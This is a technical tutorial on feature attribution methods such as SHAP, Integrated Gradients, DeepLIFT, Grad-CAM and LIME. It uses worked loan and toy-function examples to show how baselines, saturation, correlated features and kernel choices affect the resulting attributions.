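# Feature attribution for individual predictions, and its reliability when inputs are correlated or manipulated

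## Feature attributions and what they are used for

A feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a number that shows how much it mattered to one prediction. Banks use attributions to explain why a model turned down a loan, and medical researchers use them to see which measurements contributed to a predicted risk. Attribution methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the output of complex models understandable. They are appealing largely because there are few alternatives. A modern model may combine thousands of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and reading through them reveals almost nothing about any one case.

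### One loan decision

A *model*, in the sense that matters here, is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes in a row of values, the *features*, and returns a number, the *prediction*. Suppose a lender's model has four features: yearly income, debt, missed payments in the past year, and years at the current address. It computes

score = 0.05 × income − 0.05 × debt − 0.75 × missed payments,

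with income and debt in thousands of dollars. The model counts at most two missed payments, and years at the address has a weight of zero. An applicant earns $20,000, owes $10,000, has missed three payments and moved house a year ago. Her score is 1.0 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0.

Lenders usually want a probability, and the standard way to convert a score to one is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 becomes a 50% chance of repayment, and her −1.0 becomes about 27%. The lender approves applications at 50% or above, so it rejects hers.

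An attribution can break down either the probability or the raw score behind it, called the log-odds or logit. *Predicting and Explaining Customer Data Sharing in the Open Banking* (2025) used SHAP, the best-known attribution method, to compute contributions that add up to a logit. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which showed experts explanations of credit decisions, used a score between 0 and 1. The average score for "good credit" was 0.7, and the features of one unsuccessful applicant lowered it to 0.32.

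The choice of scale affects the numbers. Suppose the typical applicant earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has no missed payments, which gives a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. Earning $20,000 less lowers the raw score by exactly 1.0, regardless of the applicant's other features. It lowers the probability by about 20 percentage points for someone with no missed payments (82% to 62%) and about 23 for someone with two or more (50% to 27%). Someone has to decide which figure to report, and methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, average the two.

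*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one real number per feature. Even a rule that always returns zeros satisfies this definition, so a useful attribution must meet further conditions, and it must be clear what its numbers are supposed to measure. The definition does exclude explanations that construct an alternative input, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes these from attributions. For example, "With an income of $40,000 you would have been approved" can be true and useful to a loan applicant, but it is a counterfactual explanation and does not assign a number to each feature.

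### One prediction and the whole dataset

An attribution for one prediction is easy to confuse with a ranking of features over a whole dataset. Practitioners often build such rankings from individual attributions. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the usual method for SHAP, which is to average the absolute values of each feature's attributions over many rows.

Averaging over the dataset can hide what mattered to an individual. Suppose one applicant in ten has two or more missed payments and everyone else has none. Compared with the typical applicant, missed payments contribute −1.5 to a tenth of the scores and nothing to the rest, so their average absolute contribution is 0.15. If incomes differ from the typical one by $10,000 on average, income has an average absolute contribution of 0.5 and ranks far above missed payments. But for the woman in the example, missed payments lowered the score by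 1.5 and income by only 1.0. A lender who used the dataset-wide ranking to explain her refusal would wrongly give income as the main reason.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the main methods, describes SAGE, which ranks features by their contribution to the model's predictive performance rather than to its output. A feature can change many predictions substantially without making them much more accurate, so a SAGE ranking and an averaged SHAP ranking may differ without either being wrong.

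### Sensitivity, contribution and association

People bring at least three questions to an attribution, often without noticing that they are different.

*Sensitivity* is whether the output would change if the feature changed slightly. *Contribution* is how much of the gap between this prediction and a reference prediction the feature accounts for. *Association* is whether, in the world outside the model, people with different values of the feature repay at different rates. The table gives all three for the loan, on the raw scale, with the typical applicant as the reference. The example assumes that the lender's records show an association for every feature.

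| Feature | This applicant | Typical applicant | Sensitivity | Contribution | Associated with repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $20,000 | $40,000 | +0.05 per $1,000 | −1.0 | yes |
| Debt | $10,000 | $10,000 | −0.05 per $1,000 | 0 | yes |
| Missed payments | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | yes |
| Years at address | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Debt contributes zero because she owes exactly what the typical applicant owes, but paying it all off would still raise her score by 0.5 and her probability from 27% to 38%. Missed payments account for more of the gap than any other feature, but one more or one fewer would not change her score, because she has three and the model treats any number above two the same as two.

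Years at the address has zero weight in the model, but people who stay put may still repay more reliably. The weight could be zero because, for instance, the payment record already carries the same information. A zero attribution is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unrelated to the outcome. A large attribution doesn't prove that a feature causes the outcome, either. The −1.0 for income describes the model's arithmetic, not whether a pay rise would make this woman more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

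### Baselines and other terms

A contribution must be measured relative to something. When that is a single reference input, it is called a *baseline*. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of test cases for attribution methods, gives the usual argument for using a baseline, which is that it lets a method capture the full effect of a feature, whereas a slope captures only small local variations. Its default baseline is zero, on the grounds that people typically consider zero neutral.

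In the loan example, an all-zeros baseline is not neutral, because it represents an applicant who earns nothing, owes nothing and has missed no payments. That applicant's score is 0. Compared with this baseline, the real applicant's income contributes +1.0, her debt −0.5 and her missed payments −1.5. Her income contributed −1.0 when the baseline was the typical applicant. Both lists are correct, but they compare her with different people, so a list cannot be interpreted without its baseline.

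Many methods use a set of reference inputs, called the *background data*, and replace features they treat as unknown with values drawn from it. The reference prediction is then an average, like the 0.7 in *The explanation dialogues*. Sarpong and Commey list other common references, including the population mean and, for images, a blurred copy.

*Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction. In the table, −1.0 + 0 − 1.5 + 0 = −2.5, which is the change from the reference prediction of 1.5 to the prediction of −1.0. Completeness is a fairly weak check, because swapping the entries for income and years at the address would make the explanation wrong but leave the total at −2.5. Sensitivities need not add up to any particular total.

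The *data manifold* is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. Sarpong and Commey show why it matters with a small example. A model multiplies two features, and both equal 1, so the prediction is 1. One way to find out what each feature adds is to set the other to 0 and run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if the two features are always equal in the real data, neither of those inputs can occur. They are off-manifold, and no real case has tested how the model behaves there.

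*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. A loan officer might believe that a recent house move lowered the applicant's score by 0.8, but for this model that would be false. If a lender had trained a model that relied heavily on the application number, an attribution that ranked the application number first would be faithful, even though it would look absurd.

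### A short history

The central idea came from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each adds to the various subgroups. In 2010 Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied his value to single classifications, using random sampling to avoid going through every subset of features. Separately, in 2013, computer vision researchers at Oxford used the gradient of an image classifier's score, its slope with respect to each pixel, to draw saliency maps, which highlight the most influential pixels. LIME, published in 2016, fits a simple *surrogate model* that imitates the complex one near a single input. In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The same year, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which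 put LIME and several other methods into one additive form and showed that only Shapley values meet a certain set of conditions within it. By the end of that year, other researchers had shown that changes too small to see could substantially change an image's saliency map while the classification stayed the same.

### Where attributions are in use

SHAP has become the default attribution method for tabular data. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes a count of more than 34,000 citations for the 2017 SHAP paper by May 2025, but argues that SHAP scores can be badly misleading.

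Surveys of firms are more direct evidence of use than citations are. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports answers from 118 firms. Of the firms that used AI, 81% used an explainability method. The most popular were feature importance, meaning a general ranking of features, at 72%, and SHAP at 64%. More than half of firms used three or more methods. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and works on the kind of tabular data that SHAP suits.

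The mix of systems has changed since then. The regulators' next survey came out in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems, whereas foundation models, the closest category in 2024, made up 17% of use cases. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Even so, the 64% for SHAP probably describes an older mix of models than the one UK firms run today. Firms also know much less about the systems they buy. For systems they had built themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. This affects the choice of method, because some attribution methods need access to a model's internals and others only need to run it.

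Lending remains the standard application. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that financial institutions in the United States, where the law requires lenders to give reasons for certain refusals, commonly use SHAP and LIME for credit models. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) adds anti-money-laundering work and describes a newer arrangement in which a language model turns SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff or compliance officers. This adds a second step of interpretation between the model and the reader, and the prose may be plausible without being faithful. In August 2025, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements began to prototype explanation tools with regulators in Hong Kong and the UK, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

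In medicine, the choice of method tends to depend on the type of data. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that SHAP and LIME were dominant for structured records and that Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, was dominant for scans. *Explainable AI in healthcare* reviewed 36 studies and counted SHAP in about 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. In research on lifestyle and health, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 22 studies with explanations of this kind, 21 of which used SHAP, with a marked rise in 2025.

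These counts need some care, because a review of explainable AI selects papers that explain something. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* selected papers by medical task instead, and only 40 of its 213 studies used any explainability method. The 22 lifestyle studies were also only about a third of those in their review. SHAP dominates among researchers who explain their models, but most researchers in these two fields do not explain theirs.

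### Correlated features and manipulation

An attribution can be wrong because of an ordinary bug or too little sampling, but correlated features and deliberate manipulation cause more fundamental problems. Features are often correlated in real data. People who earn more tend to borrow more, and a late payment on one account often goes with a late payment on another. A method that varies one feature and holds the rest fixed may run the model on people who could not exist, while a method that accounts for the correlations has to decide how to divide credit among the correlated features. Attributions can also be manipulated. Whoever controls the input, the model or the background data may be able to change the attribution without changing the predictions that matter. A lender that relies on a feature it should not use has a motive to do this, and an applicant who sees only the final list of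 attributions has no easy way to tell.

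## Computing attributions from gradients

How vulnerable an attribution is to correlation or manipulation depends on how the method computes it. For neural networks, using gradients takes the least computation. The software that trains a network already computes them, and one backward pass gives a gradient for every input feature at once.

### The gradient and gradient times input

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In the loan example, the sensitivity column lists the gradients, which are +0.05 per $1,000 of income and 0 for missed payments. For images, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) writes the gradient as M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x, where S is the classifier's score for one class and M holds one value per pixel.

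A gradient doesn't account for how much of a feature is present. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums she puts into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so her next dollar should go into the second. But if she has put $10,000 into the first and $100 into the second, $10,500 of her future capital comes from the first and only $1,000 from the second. The method called *gradient times input* produces these two figures by multiplying each gradient by the feature's value.

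For a nonlinear model, gradient times input is only an approximation. *Not Just a Black Box*, an early DeepLIFT paper (2016), describes it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. The method therefore has a baseline of zero, even if the user never chose one. The estimate can be far off. For example, f = x₁² × x₂ has an output of 12 at the point (2, 3). The partial derivatives there are 2x₁x₂ = 12 and x₁² = 4, so gradient times input gives (24, 12), which adds up to 36, three times the output.

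### Saturation

A worse problem arises when the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is too, even though moving from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. The same problem affects the loan applicant's missed payments, which have a sensitivity of 0 but a contribution of −1.5.

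Saturation occurs in image classifiers as well as toy functions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots a classifier's output as a photograph fades in from a baseline. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the full photograph captures little of the increase.

Thresholds cause the opposite error. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). When x is just below 10, gradient times input attributes nothing to x. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the attribution to x jumps to 10.1, with −10 attributed to the constant term.

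### Integrated Gradients

Both errors come from looking at the slope in only one place. Integrated Gradients instead adds up slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The route is a straight line, and after a fraction α of it the model's input is x′ + α(x − x′). A further small step dα moves feature i by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα. The output changes by roughly that amount times the gradient for feature i, plus similar terms for the other features. Collecting the terms for feature i over the whole route gives

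IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In integrated gradients, a feature's attribution is its difference from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attributions together account for the whole change in the output along that line, so they sum to f(x) − f(x′).

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the input's difference from the baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which recovers the missing amount.

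For f = x₁² × x₂ with baseline (0, 0), the straight path to (2, 3) consists of the points (2α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1. The partial derivatives along this path are 12α² and 4α², which average 4 and 4/3. Multiplying these averages by 2 and 3 gives attributions of (8, 4), which sum to 12.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because none of the experimental tests they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. They show that Integrated Gradients satisfies all of the following:

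- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their predictions differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Gradients fail this, as the saturation example shows.
- **Dummy:** a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
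- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), as shown above.
- **Symmetry:** two features that play interchangeable roles in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees symmetry. The proof does not rule out methods that average over several paths. In the example, one path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) raises x₁ first and then x₂. The output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all 12. In the other order, x₁ gets all 12. Averaging the two gives (6, 6), which is the Shapley value for this baseline and satisfies the same axioms as (8, 4). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between (6, 6) and (8, 4) is somewhat subjective.

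Their practical case for the straight line is stronger. The line usually needs no more than a few hundred gradient calls, while each ordering of the features requires as many model calls as there are features. Changing features one at a time can also produce off-manifold mixtures of the input and the baseline. But the straight line can pass through off-manifold points too, such as a half-faded photograph, and several later methods change the path for this or related reasons. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Blur-IG, which goes from a blurred image to the sharp one, and Guided IG, which follows a path through points where gradients are low.

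### Choosing a baseline

Completeness holds for any baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no signal and for which the model's score is near zero. They use a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. A score near zero is not enough, because an invisible change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for a real elephant would partly reflect the altered photograph.

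Checking the first condition takes one run of the model. *WOMBAT* (2026), which presents a set of test networks that look for patterns in molecules, justifies its all-zeros baseline by confirming that none of the networks detects a pattern in that input.

Zero often has a meaning, though. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A reading of 0 would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for "unknown". If a patient's reading really were 0, the difference from the baseline would be 0 and blood sugar would get no attribution, however strongly it raised the predicted risk. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale, even if the classifier depends on them, and a white baseline gives none to the white parts.

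Using the mean as the baseline also causes problems. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection whose state circles one of two lobes and then the other. With the mean state as the baseline, all variables show little importance near the centre, where the state is close to the mean. The paper also warns that in high dimensions the mean is often a state that never occurs, so the model may have learned nothing reliable about it.

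These choices can have a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, a measure of attribution quality on which higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zeros baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method, which takes a different path, varied by only 0.03 across the same baselines. The gap between the three scores is more informative than their order, because such tests have to remove pixels and may favour a baseline that resembles how they remove them. In the 2020 comparison, the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

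Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains tumour detection in microscope slides, uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline for a slide with a tumour. This suits a pathologist who wants to know how the slide differs from a healthy one.

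When no single input is a convincing reference, one can average over many. Expected gradients, introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), repeatedly draws a baseline x′ from the background data and a random fraction α, and averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

A black pixel now receives attribution from every sampled baseline image that is not black at that position. The attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baselines.

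Averaging over baselines reduces dependence on any one baseline, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes, but someone still has to choose the background data. In the tumour study, baselines drawn at random from the whole dataset worked less well because some came from the same class as the slide, which blurred the contrast the pathologists wanted to see.

### Checking the numerical error

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. The original recipe evaluates the gradient at the end of each step and takes the average. For f = x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3), it gives:

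| Steps | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 10 | 9.24 | 4.62 | 13.86 |
| 100 | 8.12 | 4.06 | 12.18 |
| Exact | 8 | 4 | 12 |

With one step and a zero baseline, this method is gradient times input. With ten steps, the total is still 15.5% too high. Evaluating the gradient at the midpoint of each step is far more accurate here, and ten steps then give a total of 11.97.

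Completeness lets one check for error without knowing the exact attributions. One can add up the computed attributions, compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increase the number of steps if the gap is large relative to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Expected gradients needs more samples for the same accuracy because it averages over baselines as well as positions on the path. Errors in individual features can cancel in the total, so it also helps to double the number of steps once and see whether the ranking of features changes.

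### SmoothGrad

Maps of raw gradients tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues found a likely reason. When they changed an image too slightly for a person to see, the gradient for a single pixel still varied widely, although the model classified the image correctly throughout. This variation also makes gradients vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to the input.

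SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise).

The developers recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 samples.

The method is a sensible choice for studying sensitivity when the raw map is too speckled to read, but it does not measure how much each feature contributed to the output. In the saturation example, nearly all noisy copies of x = 2 remain on the flat part of the function, so the average gradient stays close to 0. The evidence for the method is also mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those from raw or integrated gradients, but a more coherent map does not necessarily reflect the network's computation more accurately.

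Smoothing usually goes wrong when too much noise is added. A black pixel is at the bottom of its range, so about half of its noisy copies have values that no image can contain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the speckle that survives smoothing to these impossible inputs, and puts their share at up to 12.6% in a simple experiment. One can compute the map at several noise levels. If the highlighted region moves as the noise grows, the map depends on the noise level as well as on the network.

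### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call these shares relevance and require each layer to pass on the total it received. Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get relevance 1.5 and 0.5.

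The rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −2.99, which total 0.01, and has relevance 0.5. Its inputs then get relevances of 150 and −149.5. The common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the total before dividing. With ε = 0.1, the inputs get about 13.6 and −13.6, but these sum to only 0.045, so most of the neuron's relevance is lost. Constant terms in the network also absorb relevance. Another rule from Bach and colleagues, αβ, divides positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user choose the weight of each.

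Many networks use only rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). For these, Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so it has the same problem with saturation. In the example at x = 2, it assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to x. Gradient times input is simpler to run, so the ε-rule is hard to justify for such a network. LRP is more useful when the user wants to weight positive and negative evidence differently. It is also more useful when the network contains steps without a usable gradient, because its rules do not require derivatives.

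A sum of relevances well below the output suggests a problem, because it means that constants or ε have absorbed the rest. So does a map in which a few features have enormous values. Ancona and colleagues observed such maps in networks with sigmoid or softplus units, which have nonzero output when their input is zero. A neuron of this kind can have substantial relevance while its total input is close to zero, and dividing by that total produces the enormous values.

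### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it divides up the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, called the reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron's activation changes. Its basic rule, Rescale, then replaces the gradient at each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

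In the saturation example with reference 0, the input to the unit max(0, 1 − x) changes from 1 to −1, and its output changes from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is ½, whereas the gradient is 0. Multiplying this ratio by the change of 2 in x gives an attribution of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients. The threshold artefact also disappears, since x = 10.1 gets an attribution of 0.1.

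DeepLIFT takes one backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, especially for simple networks. This makes it useful when there are many predictions to explain. But in networks that multiply activations by each other, as the gates in some recurrent networks do, DeepLIFT can lose completeness, meaning that the attributions no longer add up to the change in output.

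A second failure leaves the total intact. Consider two networks that compute

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and
g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Both pairs sum to the output of 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. The Rescale rule therefore violates implementation invariance, and a user with only one network can notice this only by comparing a few cases against Integrated Gradients.

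Rescale can also give all the credit to one of two features that the model needs together. For min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0), both Rescale and Integrated Gradients give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative changes separately and splits the credit equally in this case. They tested it on simulated DNA, where one task was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale all occasionally missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the network's final layer corrected this. However, RevealCancel can give credit to noise below a unit's threshold, so they kept Rescale for the earlier layers.

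They also advise explaining the raw score rather than the probability. If the score is x₁ + x₂, inputs of (50, 0) raise the probability from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ is credited with the whole increase, about 0.5. Inputs of (100, 100) also raise it to almost 1, but the two inputs now split the credit, so x₁ is credited with only about 0.25 even though its value has doubled.

### Grad-CAM

Doctors and engineers who look at scans or photographs often want to know which region mattered, and pixel-by-pixel numbers are too fine for that. Grad-CAM answers at a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and record in a *feature map* where each filter responds. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the maps Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over all positions in each map to get one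 weight αₖ, and compute

max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The result is a grid, 14 by 14 in the networks tested, which is enlarged and laid over the image. Setting negative values to zero leaves only evidence for the class.

The main advantage is that the map depends on the class. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the map for each animal's class covers that animal, while several sharper methods produce nearly identical maps for both. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, and 56.5% of the boxes were wrong, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients from the same network. These error rates measure how well a map finds the object, which is not quite the same as finding what the network used. The grid is also too coarse to show whether the network recognised the cat by its stripes or by its ears.

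Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network after permanently cutting the connections that carry information from the bottom 24% of the image. The correct label was still among its top five predictions 87% of the time. They then gave it images with one object in the part it could use and another of the same class in the part it could not. Grad-CAM highlighted both objects, even though it passes the standard randomisation checks.

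Grad-CAM can highlight positions the network ignores because it averages each filter's gradients across positions. Suppose a filter responds with strength 4 at two positions, and the network uses only the first, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives both positions 2. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes HiResCAM, which multiplies each response by the gradient at its own position and gives 4 and 0.

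Grad-CAM is still reasonable for a quick look at which object a classifier responded to. HiResCAM is safer when the exact location matters, such as when a radiologist wants to know whether a network used the lesion or a label in the corner of the scan. With either method, if covering a highlighted area of the image doesn't change the prediction, the map may be unreliable.

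## Computing attributions by removing or changing features

*Occlusion* is an attribution method that involves covering part of an image to see whether the prediction changes. It requires no access to the model's internals. It also works for decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because their output changes in jumps. LIME and the Shapley methods also change some of the features, run the model again and compare the outputs.

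### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a reference value and records the change in the output. The loan applicant has a 27% predicted chance of repayment. Changing only her income to the typical $40,000 raises it to 50%, so her income gets an attribution of −23 percentage points. Changing only her missed payments to zero raises it to 62%, so they get −35. The method needs one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original prediction.

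The two attributions add up to −58 points, but the gap between her and the typical applicant is 55. On the raw scale, they would be −1.0 and −1.5 and add up exactly to the gap, because the raw score is a plain sum. On the probability scale, each feature's effect depends on the value of the other, and occlusion measures each effect only with the other feature at her value.

The error is much worse when either of two features is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose another lender's model subtracts 2 points from the score of anyone with a default or a bankruptcy on record, and an applicant has both. Removing either record alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. Occlusion therefore attributes zero to each record, although together they lower the score by 2 points. When an effect requires both features, occlusion attributes too much. For f = x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3),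 setting either input to 0 takes the output from 12 to 0, so occlusion gives (12, 12), which sums to twice the output.

Neighbouring pixels in an image carry overlapping information, so occlusion usually covers a whole square of pixels at a time. According to *SAM* (2020), a study of how settings affect attributions, this can leave square artefacts in the attribution map. Removing several features together reveals their joint effects, but it requires choosing which groups to remove and how much weight to give each.

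### LIME

LIME removes random groups and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be on or off. For text these are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching random parts off, and run the model on each copy.
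3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, such as exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ is the *kernel width*.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, usually with a limit on how many parts it may use.

The linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions. Running the original model takes nearly all the computing time. With 5,000 copies, a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds to explain on a laptop in 2016, while one from an image classifier took around 10 minutes.

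The kernel width has no correct value, and it changes the attributions. Take f = x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3) again, with "off" meaning 0. The output is 12 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose each on/off combination comes up equally often, and each feature that is off multiplies the combination's weight by w. The least-squares fit then gives both features a coefficient of 12/(1 + w). In the standard software for tabular data, w = exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width, and the default for d features is ν = √(0.75d).

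| Kernel width ν | w | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | close to 0 | close to (12, 12) |
| 0.61 (half the default) | 0.26 | (9.5, 9.5) |
| 1.22 (default) | 0.72 | (7.0, 7.0) |
| 2.45 (twice the default) | 0.92 | (6.2, 6.2) |
| Very large | close to 1 | close to (6, 6) |

A very narrow kernel keeps only the copies with a single feature missing, so it reproduces occlusion, while a very wide kernel weights all copies equally.

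The kernel width can also change a coefficient's sign. For f = 3x₁x₂ − 2x₁ at (1, 1), switching x₁ on adds 1 to the output if x₂ is on and subtracts 2 if it is off. A narrow kernel gives x₁ a coefficient near +1, and a wide one gives it −0.5. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found such a reversal in a model trained on wine data. They recommend wide kernels, where the coefficients stabilise, and consider the default width satisfactory. This is sensible for stability, but a kernel so wide that all copies count equally no longer describes the neighbourhood of the input. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that even a slight change of width can alter the coefficients substantially.

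For tabular data, the default software also divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal numbers of training rows. A feature counts as "on" when the copy's value lies in the same range as the original's. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficient approaches the feature's slope times the difference between the mean of the input's range and the average of the other ranges' means. Suppose the slope for x₁ is 1, its training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input has x₁ = 1. With four ranges, the input's range runs from 0 to 5 and has a mean of 2.5, while the means of the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient approaches 3.33. With five ranges, the input falls in the middle one, from −2 to 2. Its mean is 0, and so is the average of the other four, so the coefficient approaches 0 even though the model is the same. In Garreau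 and von Luxburg's experiment with ten features, going from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

Two inputs whose features fall in the same ranges also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. LIME draws each feature separately, so its copies don't preserve correlations in the training data, and many can be off-manifold.

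### Repeating a LIME run

Running LIME again with a different random seed produces different copies and therefore different coefficients. This variation is sampling error, unlike the effect of the kernel width, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved that it vanishes as the number of copies grows.

A stable explanation can require many copies. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a breast cancer classifier 100 times, using 1,000 copies and listing the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared in every list, and even their order varied. *SAM* found that LIME's image maps often changed with the random seed. *GLIME* (2023) attributes much of the instability on images to the narrow default kernel, which gives most copies so little weight that the fit depends on only a few.

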